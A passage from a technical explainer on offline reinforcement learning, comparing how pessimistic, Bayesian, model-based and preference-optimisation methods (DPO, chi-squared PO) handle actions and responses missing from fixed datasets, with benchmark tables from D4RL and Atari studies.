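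Xiao and colleagues argue that the conditions for pessimism are easier to meet. Suppose that m of the k actions, chosen at random, have unlimited samples and the rest have one each. They show that pessimism has the better bound with probability at least

1 − m!(k − m)!/k!

This is 99.6% with ten actions, five of them well sampled, but only 50% with two actions, one of them well sampled, as at A. The comparison uses upper bounds on the losses, so the paper also reports simulations with 100 actions. Pessimism did better when the behaviour policy often took the best action or a nearly optimal one, and optimism did better when it seldom took the good actions and often took the others.

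One can prove that no offline algorithm is close to the best possible on every problem, because any algorithm that does as well as possible in one environment does arbitrarily worse than some other algorithm in another. Pessimism is still justified if we judge each loss relative to how hard it is to predict the value of the best action in that problem. By this standard, a loss counts for less when the dataset has few samples of the best action.

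These results are compatible with those of Rashidinejad and colleagues, who consider problems with a limited C*, where the data contain the best action reasonably often. Xiao and colleagues fix the counts and allow any action to be the best. The case for pessimism therefore depends on what one believes about where the data came from. Experienced physicians' records probably contain good treatments, which favours pessimism, while a log from a badly designed controller might contain mostly bad actions.

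If that belief is wrong, more data of the same kind don't help. In the high world, the pessimistic learner loses 5 at γ = 0.9, however many times the dataset records staying. At γ = 0.99, staying is worth 50 and leaving 100, so the learner loses 50. Buckman and colleagues saw a milder version of this in Freeway, a simplified video game. Their pessimistic learner did barely better than copying the data, although a learner with no penalty was close to optimal on some of the same datasets.

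### Averaging over possible worlds

A Bayesian learner maximizes its average return across the worlds it considers possible, rather than its guaranteed return. The data don't change its beliefs about an unrelated unseen action, so its choice depends on the prior. If the low and high worlds are equally likely, leaving A is worth 5 on average, the same as staying. If the high world has a probability of 60%, leaving is worth 6 on average, so the learner leaves, despite a 40% chance of getting nothing.

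The approach has more to offer when a bad choice is reversible. Change the example so that leaving leads straight back to A and pays either 0 every time or 1 every time, with equal probability. A policy that can't react to what it observes averages 5, however often it leaves. But an agent that leaves once, sees the reward and then repeats the better action does much better:

| Policy | If leaving pays 0 | If leaving pays 1 | Average |
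|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always leave | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Leave once, then repeat the better action | 4.5 | 10 | 7.25 |

The trial can lose at most 0.5, and its expected gain is positive if the learner gives the good case a probability above 1/11 (about 9%). This is why Ni and colleagues' adaptive agent doesn't need an explicit penalty.

This approach needs a prior that gives reasonable weight to the true world. It also needs mistakes to do little enough harm that the agent can learn from them. In the original example, leaving takes the agent to Z permanently, so once it sees a reward of 0, it can no longer go back and stay.

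## What do trained systems do at actions missing from their data?

The two-world argument shows that the data can't determine the value of leaving A. It leaves open what value a particular trained network will output for leaving, and how much harm that output does in practice. Experiments can answer these questions because most of them use simulators. Researchers train the policy without access to the simulator, then run the finished policy in it and compare the estimated values with the rewards the policy collects.

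Many of these experiments use D4RL, a public collection of datasets, mostly from simulated robot tasks. It rescales returns so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. "Medium" data come from a policy about a third as good as the expert. "Medium-replay" or "mixed" data contain the experience collected while training such a policy, and "medium-expert" data are half medium and half expert.

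### Two agents, one dataset

In an early demonstration, Fujimoto and colleagues trained an algorithm called DDPG on fixed datasets for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. DDPG has two networks. One estimates values, and the other learns to output an action with a high estimated value for each state. Nothing in this procedure keeps those actions close to the recorded ones.

The experiment used three datasets:

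- **Final buffer.** An online DDPG agent trained for 1 million steps with a lot of random noise in its actions, and the dataset kept every transition. The noise was meant to give wide coverage.
- **Concurrent.** An online agent trained for 1 million steps with less noise. A second agent trained alongside it on the same stored transitions but never acted.
- **Imitation.** A fully trained agent collected 1 million transitions as an expert.

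In all three cases, the offline agent did much worse than the agent that collected the data. Its value estimates were unstable or grew without limit. On the expert data, it soon preferred actions that the expert hadn't taken, because the value network gave them high estimates, and it failed to learn the task.

The concurrent dataset gives the cleanest comparison because both agents used the same algorithm and the same transitions, but only the online agent could try the actions it overrated. Its value estimates stayed stable, while the offline agent performed far worse in every trial.

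These results date from 2018 and concern an algorithm with no protection against unseen actions. They show that the failure can happen even with a million transitions and a fairly simple robot, but not that it always happens.

### Atari games

Other early results looked more encouraging. Agarwal and colleagues reported in 2019 that standard algorithms could nearly match an online agent on Atari video games when trained on that agent's entire history of 50 million steps. That history includes actions from many successive policies, from beginner to expert.

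In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019) tested algorithms on a narrower kind of data. They trained an agent online for 10 million steps, froze it, and had it collect 10 million new transitions. Many of the algorithms, including some designed for offline learning, did worse than the frozen agent.

The frozen agent played 80% of its episodes with a 20% chance of taking a random action at each step. Atari games have at most 18 actions, so each action had at least a 1.1% chance of being chosen at every step of those episodes. Deterministic positivity, to use the term from patient records, therefore held at the screens these episodes reached. But in many games an exact screen rarely recurs, so most actions at most screens were still missing from the data by chance, and the networks had to infer their values from other screens.

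The best algorithm in the comparison was a version of BCQ for discrete actions. It first trains a network to imitate the data. Q-learning may then consider an action only if the network gives it a probability more than τ times that of the most likely action. With τ = 0.3, if the most likely action has probability 60%, every action below 18% is excluded. Setting τ to 0 gives ordinary Q-learning, and setting it to 1 gives pure imitation. This version of BCQ matched or outperformed the frozen agent playing without random actions. The paper compares its behaviour to robust imitation and notes that merely matching the behaviour policy is often unsatisfactory.

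### Wrong values with a perfect model

Methods such as MOPO train a policy inside a learned model, where it can try actions that the dataset lacks. Researchers usually attributed the remaining failures to errors in the model. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this explanation by replacing the learned model with the simulator's true dynamics and leaving everything else unchanged.

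If model error were the whole problem, scores should have risen. On most datasets they collapsed:

| Robot and dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 101.1 |
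| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

MOBILE is a leading method that penalises uncertain predictions. With the true dynamics there is no uncertainty and the penalty is zero, so the third column applies to every method that uses this kind of penalty. Sims and colleagues propose RAVL as a remedy.

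The cause is the length of the practice runs, or rollouts. Each rollout starts at a recorded state and stops after k steps, because errors in a learned model build up. Suppose a robot starts at position 0 on a line, moves at most 1 per step, and stops after three steps. It can reach position 1.5 on its second step and then act from there, but it can reach 2.5 only on its third step, when the rollout ends. Position 2.5 therefore appears in the training data as an outcome, but the robot never takes an action there.

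Sims and colleagues call such states edge-of-reach states. Bellman backups use their values to update the values of other states, but no backup corrects the edge-of-reach values. Maximisation then favours whichever of these arbitrary values are too high.

In a small test problem, an agent starts in a central square and moves around a plane. Each rollout lasts 10 steps, although a full episode lasts 30. Performance improved for about 25 rounds of training. The policy then began to move toward places where it had no experience, and after about 160 rounds it reached the edge-of-reach states and performance collapsed. The final policy moved toward an arbitrary point on the edge, regardless of reward. When Sims and colleagues inserted the correct values only at edge-of-reach states, which were 0.4% of the states visited in training, the agent learned the task.

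False rewards from a learned model did not explain the values observed on a D4RL dataset. Those values would have required rewards of around 100 million, but the model's rewards stayed below 10 and did not exceed the true rewards.

This failure differs from the one in the two-world argument. With the true dynamics available, the learner could have found out what happens at an edge-of-reach state by continuing the rollout, but the training procedure didn't do this. In the two-world argument, the 200 transitions from A and B contain no information about leaving. The HalfCheetah medium and mixed results also show that edge-of-reach states are not harmful on every dataset.

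RAVL trains several value networks and uses the lowest of their estimates in each backup. In the test problem, the networks disagreed much more at edge-of-reach states than elsewhere, so taking the lowest estimate mainly reduced the values at those states, as intended.

### Longer practice runs

Another remedy is to let the rollouts continue. After H steps, the target for a value is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(H−1) r_H + γ^H × (estimated value where the rollout stops)

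With γ = 0.99, an error in the last value has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.37 after 100 and less than 0.01 after 500.

Ni and colleagues tested this in 2026 with an agent called NEUBAY, which does not penalize uncertainty. It stops a rollout when disagreement among an ensemble of models exceeds a threshold, which is a quantile of their disagreement on the recorded state-action pairs. A quantile of 0.9 sets the threshold at the level that 90% of those pairs do not exceed, and 1.0 sets it at the highest level found on any of them.

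| Threshold | D4RL locomotion, 12 datasets | NeoRL locomotion, 9 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 80.1 | 64.7 |
| 0.999 | 69.6 | 58.8 |
| 0.99 | 45.1 | 36.3 |
| 0.9 | 22.5 | 16.7 |

NeoRL is another collection of robot datasets, with narrower coverage. At a threshold of 0.9, scores fell to 5 or less on 16 datasets, and the agents' value estimates were far above the returns they achieved. At a threshold of 1.0, the longest quarter of rollouts typically lasted at least 64 steps, and on some datasets at least 512.

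Longer rollouts replace an arbitrary final value with the model's predicted rewards, so the result depends on how well the model generalises. The model generalised well enough on many of these datasets, but not all. On Hopper's medium data, NEUBAY scored 54.2 without a penalty and 105.8 with one. Ni and colleagues sorted 33 datasets by quality and coverage. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 low-quality datasets, 5 of the 7 with medium quality and moderate coverage, and only 3 of the 15 with medium quality and narrow coverage.

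These scores also depend on information that a purely offline user, such as a hospital with only its records, would not have. Ni and colleagues chose two of NEUBAY's settings separately for each dataset by running the finished policies in the true environment. They describe this as common practice.

### Where the highest estimates are

Many value networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Far from the training data, the estimates of such a network tend to follow a straight line, so if they are rising at the edge of the data, they keep rising beyond it.

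*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) measures the effect on action choice. The experiment trains a value network using only recorded next actions, so estimates for unseen actions can't enter the training targets. It then finds the action with the highest estimated value at each state. The table gives the average size of these actions as a fraction of the largest possible size.

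| Dataset | Recorded actions | Highest-valued actions |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| Pen, cloned | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| AntMaze, umaze-diverse | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| AntMaze, ultra-diverse | 0.81 | 0.98 |

In the Pen task a robotic hand turns a pen, and in AntMaze a four-legged robot walks to a goal. In all four cases, the actions with the highest estimates are close to the limit of what the robot can do. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to a standard size, barely changed the figures. The table shows that a policy that follows the estimates will choose actions outside the data, even when the training targets never used such an action. It doesn't prove that the estimates are wrong, since an extreme action is sometimes the best one.

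The paper's algorithm, PARS, makes value estimates decrease outside the range of the data. It multiplies the rewards by a constant and uses layer normalisation in the network, which together weaken the effect of updates at recorded actions on the estimates for distant ones. It also trains the network to output the lowest possible value for actions that no robot could perform, such as a motor command 100 times the limit.

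In one regression test, the true function is a constant c times the distance from the centre of a square, and the data cover only a disc of radius 0.5 around that centre. With layer normalisation, raising c from 1 to 100 lowered the predictions outside the disc relative to those inside. But the true function keeps rising, from 0.5c at the edge of the disc to 1.41c at the corners of the square, so predictions that decrease outside the disc are too low. The paper accepts this error, arguing that the true trend there can't be learned from the data and that the network's estimates should therefore stay below the best recorded value.

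Actions that lie between recorded ones are an easier case. *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and its Neighborhood* moves the values of these actions, and of others close to the data, towards the values of recorded neighbours. This assumes that values vary smoothly, which is more plausible over short distances.

### Value error and returns

A policy can do well with inaccurate values if they rank the actions correctly. Zhang and colleagues measured both value error and performance in 2026. To measure error, they started episodes from 1,000 randomly selected states and compared the estimated values with the discounted rewards that the policy then collected. Each table cell gives the value error, then the D4RL score.

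| Dataset | TD3+BC | CQL | TD3PA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 132.9 / 48.3 | 36.2 / 47.0 | 17.5 / 46.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 341.4 / 90.7 | 32.8 / 90.7 | 16.4 / 92.1 |
| AntMaze, umaze | 86.4 / 78.6 | 54.6 / 74.0 | 54.2 / 95.0 |
| AntMaze, large-play | 110.9 / 0.2 | 65.8 / 15.8 | 64.3 / 65.2 |

TD3+BC adds a training term that pulls the policy's actions towards the recorded ones. TD3PA, Zhang and colleagues' modification of it, shifts each action slightly towards actions with a high value and little disagreement between two value networks.

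On HalfCheetah's medium data, TD3+BC has more than seven times the error of TD3PA but scores slightly higher. On AntMaze's large-play data, CQL and TD3PA have almost the same error, but TD3PA scores about four times as much. A small average error is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a good policy. The measurement includes every action the policy takes, whether close to the data or far from it, so it can't show how much of the error comes from unseen actions.

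### Sorting unseen actions into good and bad

Most of these methods treat all unfamiliar actions as suspect. In *Beyond Penalization*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) try to separate the beneficial ones from the harmful ones. Their algorithm, DOSER, uses diffusion models, which learn to remove random noise from examples. Such a model usually restores familiar examples better than unfamiliar ones, so DOSER measures unfamiliarity by the size of the model's error. It uses one model for actions in a given state and another for states.

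When the policy proposes an unfamiliar action, DOSER labels it in three steps:

1. A separate network, trained on the recorded transitions, predicts the next state.
2. If the diffusion model for states finds the predicted state unfamiliar, DOSER labels the action detrimental.
3. Otherwise, DOSER compares the estimated value of the predicted state with that of the state predicted for the best familiar action. It labels the action beneficial if the first value is at least as high, and detrimental if it is lower.

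Training then lowers the values of detrimental actions towards the lowest possible. For a beneficial action, the target is 0.9 times the sum of the best familiar action's value and the difference between the two next-state values.

The labels thus depend on a predicted next state for an action that the data don't contain. In the three-state example, all 200 recorded transitions end in A, so a network trained on them would probably predict that leaving also leads to A. State A is familiar, and it is also where staying leads, so the two values are equal and DOSER would label leaving beneficial. The label would be the same in the high and low worlds. (The target would be 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so a learner that matched it exactly would still choose to stay.)

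Wang and colleagues handle this in their theory by assuming that the L1 error of the predicted transitions is at most a constant ε at every state-action pair, including unseen ones. The resulting bound on the value error is at least γ/(1−γ) × Q_max × ε, where Q_max is the largest possible value. If leaving really leads to Z, ε is 2 and the bound is at least 9 × 10 × 2 = 180, although no value in the problem exceeds 10.

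The experimental support is better, though modest. DOSER averaged 93.2 on nine D4RL datasets for walking and running robots, against 93.0 for the next best method and 77.6 for CQL. Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the algorithm to see what each contributes:

| Version | Average score, nine datasets |
|---|---|
| Penalise every unfamiliar action | 91.6 |
| Penalise only those labelled detrimental | 92.1 |
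| Also raise the values of those labelled beneficial | 93.2 |

The labels and the bonus together add 1.6 points. The largest gain is on HalfCheetah's medium-replay data, where the score rises from 58.8 to 63.0, while the score on Walker2d's medium-expert data barely changes. The improvement is indirect evidence for the labels, since they would probably lower the returns if they were usually wrong. It doesn't show how many labels are right, and it applies to robots whose movements a network can predict well from nearby data. Wang and colleagues list the accuracy of the learned models among the method's main limitations.

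Another test compared ways of detecting unfamiliar actions on a simple task where an agent moves along a line towards a target. The diffusion models clearly separated recorded from unrecorded regions, while an ensemble of five networks often classed unrecorded state-action pairs as familiar. This matters for every method that relies on disagreement between networks. But even perfect detection would only identify the missing actions, without giving their values.

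### Language models and preference data

Developers also train language models on fixed datasets. A typical preference dataset contains prompts, each with two responses and a record of which one a person preferred. In reinforcement learning terms, the prompt is the state and the whole response is the action. The transitions are fully known, because a response follows its prompt, but the data don't establish how good responses outside the dataset are.

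Almost all possible responses are missing from the dataset. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, and the dataset contains two for each prompt.

A common training method is direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023. It starts from a reference model π_ref and trains a new model π to lower this loss:

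−log σ( β log[ π(y₊)/π_ref(y₊) ] − β log[ π(y₋)/π_ref(y₋) ] )

Here y₊ and y₋ are the preferred and rejected responses to the same prompt, β is a positive constant, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss falls when the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

No other response appears in the formula. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, and the dataset compares the first two but lacks the third:

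| | Reference model | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response | 49.5% | 90.75% | 9.17% |
| Rejected response | 49.5% | 8.25% | 0.83% |
| Missing response | 1% | 1% | 90% |
| DPO loss at β = 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.580 | 0.580 |

Both trained models make the preferred response 11 times as likely as the rejected one, so they have the same loss. But Model 2 gives the missing response 90% of the time, and the data don't show whether that response is excellent or harmful. The loss can fall even when the preferred response becomes much less likely than before, as it did in Model 2.

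The loss doesn't determine which of the two outcomes training comes closer to. A real network can't set each probability separately, so its design and starting weights influence the result.

### Controlling the missing responses

Online methods can control the missing responses by sampling from the model during training. They train a reward model on the preference data, generate new responses, and adjust the language model to raise the estimated reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The usual penalty is β times the KL divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses from the new model. In the example, the KL divergence is 0.40 for Model 1 and 3.86 for Model 2, so the penalty favours Model 1. Computing the penalty needs no further human judgments.

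*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that offline methods such as DPO need global coverage to reach the best policy: the data must cover the responses of every policy the learner might end up with. Online methods can succeed with partial coverage, because the KL penalty keeps them near the reference model. The paper also proposes a hybrid that applies the DPO loss to recorded pairs and a KL penalty to freshly sampled responses. In the paper's experiments, the hybrid did better than DPO.

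"Online" here means that the model generates new responses, not that people judge them. If the reward model is trained on the same fixed preference data, its score for a new kind of response is still an extrapolation, and the two-world argument applies to it.

The KL penalty is also weak against rare responses, because it grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio. Suppose the reference model gives some type of response one time in a million. A new model with a KL divergence of 1 could give it about 9.5% of the time. Huang, Zhan and colleagues address this in a 2024 paper, *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, with the χ² divergence:

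½ Σ π_ref(y) ( π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1 )², summed over all responses y

Because the ratio is squared, a χ² divergence of 1 allows the same type of response only about 0.14% of the time.

The χPO algorithm replaces log z in the DPO loss with z + log z, where z = π/π_ref. With this change, the two models in the three-response example no longer tie. At β = 0.1, the loss is 0.51 for Model 1 and 0.57 for Model 2, because the preferred response has to become more likely in absolute terms to get the full benefit of the added z term.

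Huang and colleagues prove that χPO's guarantee depends on how well the data cover the policy one wants to match, rather than every policy. Pessimistic methods need the same single-policy coverage, and the χ² term serves as χPO's pessimistic penalty. The proof also assumes that the model class contains a suitable policy. Because the guarantee is relative to policies that the data cover, it does not ensure that χPO will find an excellent response that the reference model almost never gives.

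### What pretraining may add

Language models often respond sensibly to prompts that no preference dataset contains. A plausible reason is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a large body of text before it is trained on preferences. Pretraining gives related sentences similar internal representations, so a change learned from one response can carry over to others. For instance, if people consistently reject insulting answers in English, training on those comparisons may also make insults less likely in French, because the model already represents insults in the two languages similarly.

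In the linear example's terms, pretraining supplies the features, and the preference data are used to estimate their weights. That can be enough to predict preferences between unseen responses if people's preferences follow those features. The preference data can't show whether they do for kinds of prompts missing from the dataset. Suppose people prefer the more detailed answer in every recorded comparison, and none of the prompts asks how to make a poison. The same dataset could come from people who want detail everywhere or from people who want a refusal when the prompt asks how to make a poison.

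Pretraining text may well help the model distinguish the two cases, since it contains a lot about poisons and what people consider dangerous. Developers can check this by sampling the trained model's responses to such prompts and having people judge them. Those judgments would be new data about responses missing from the original dataset.
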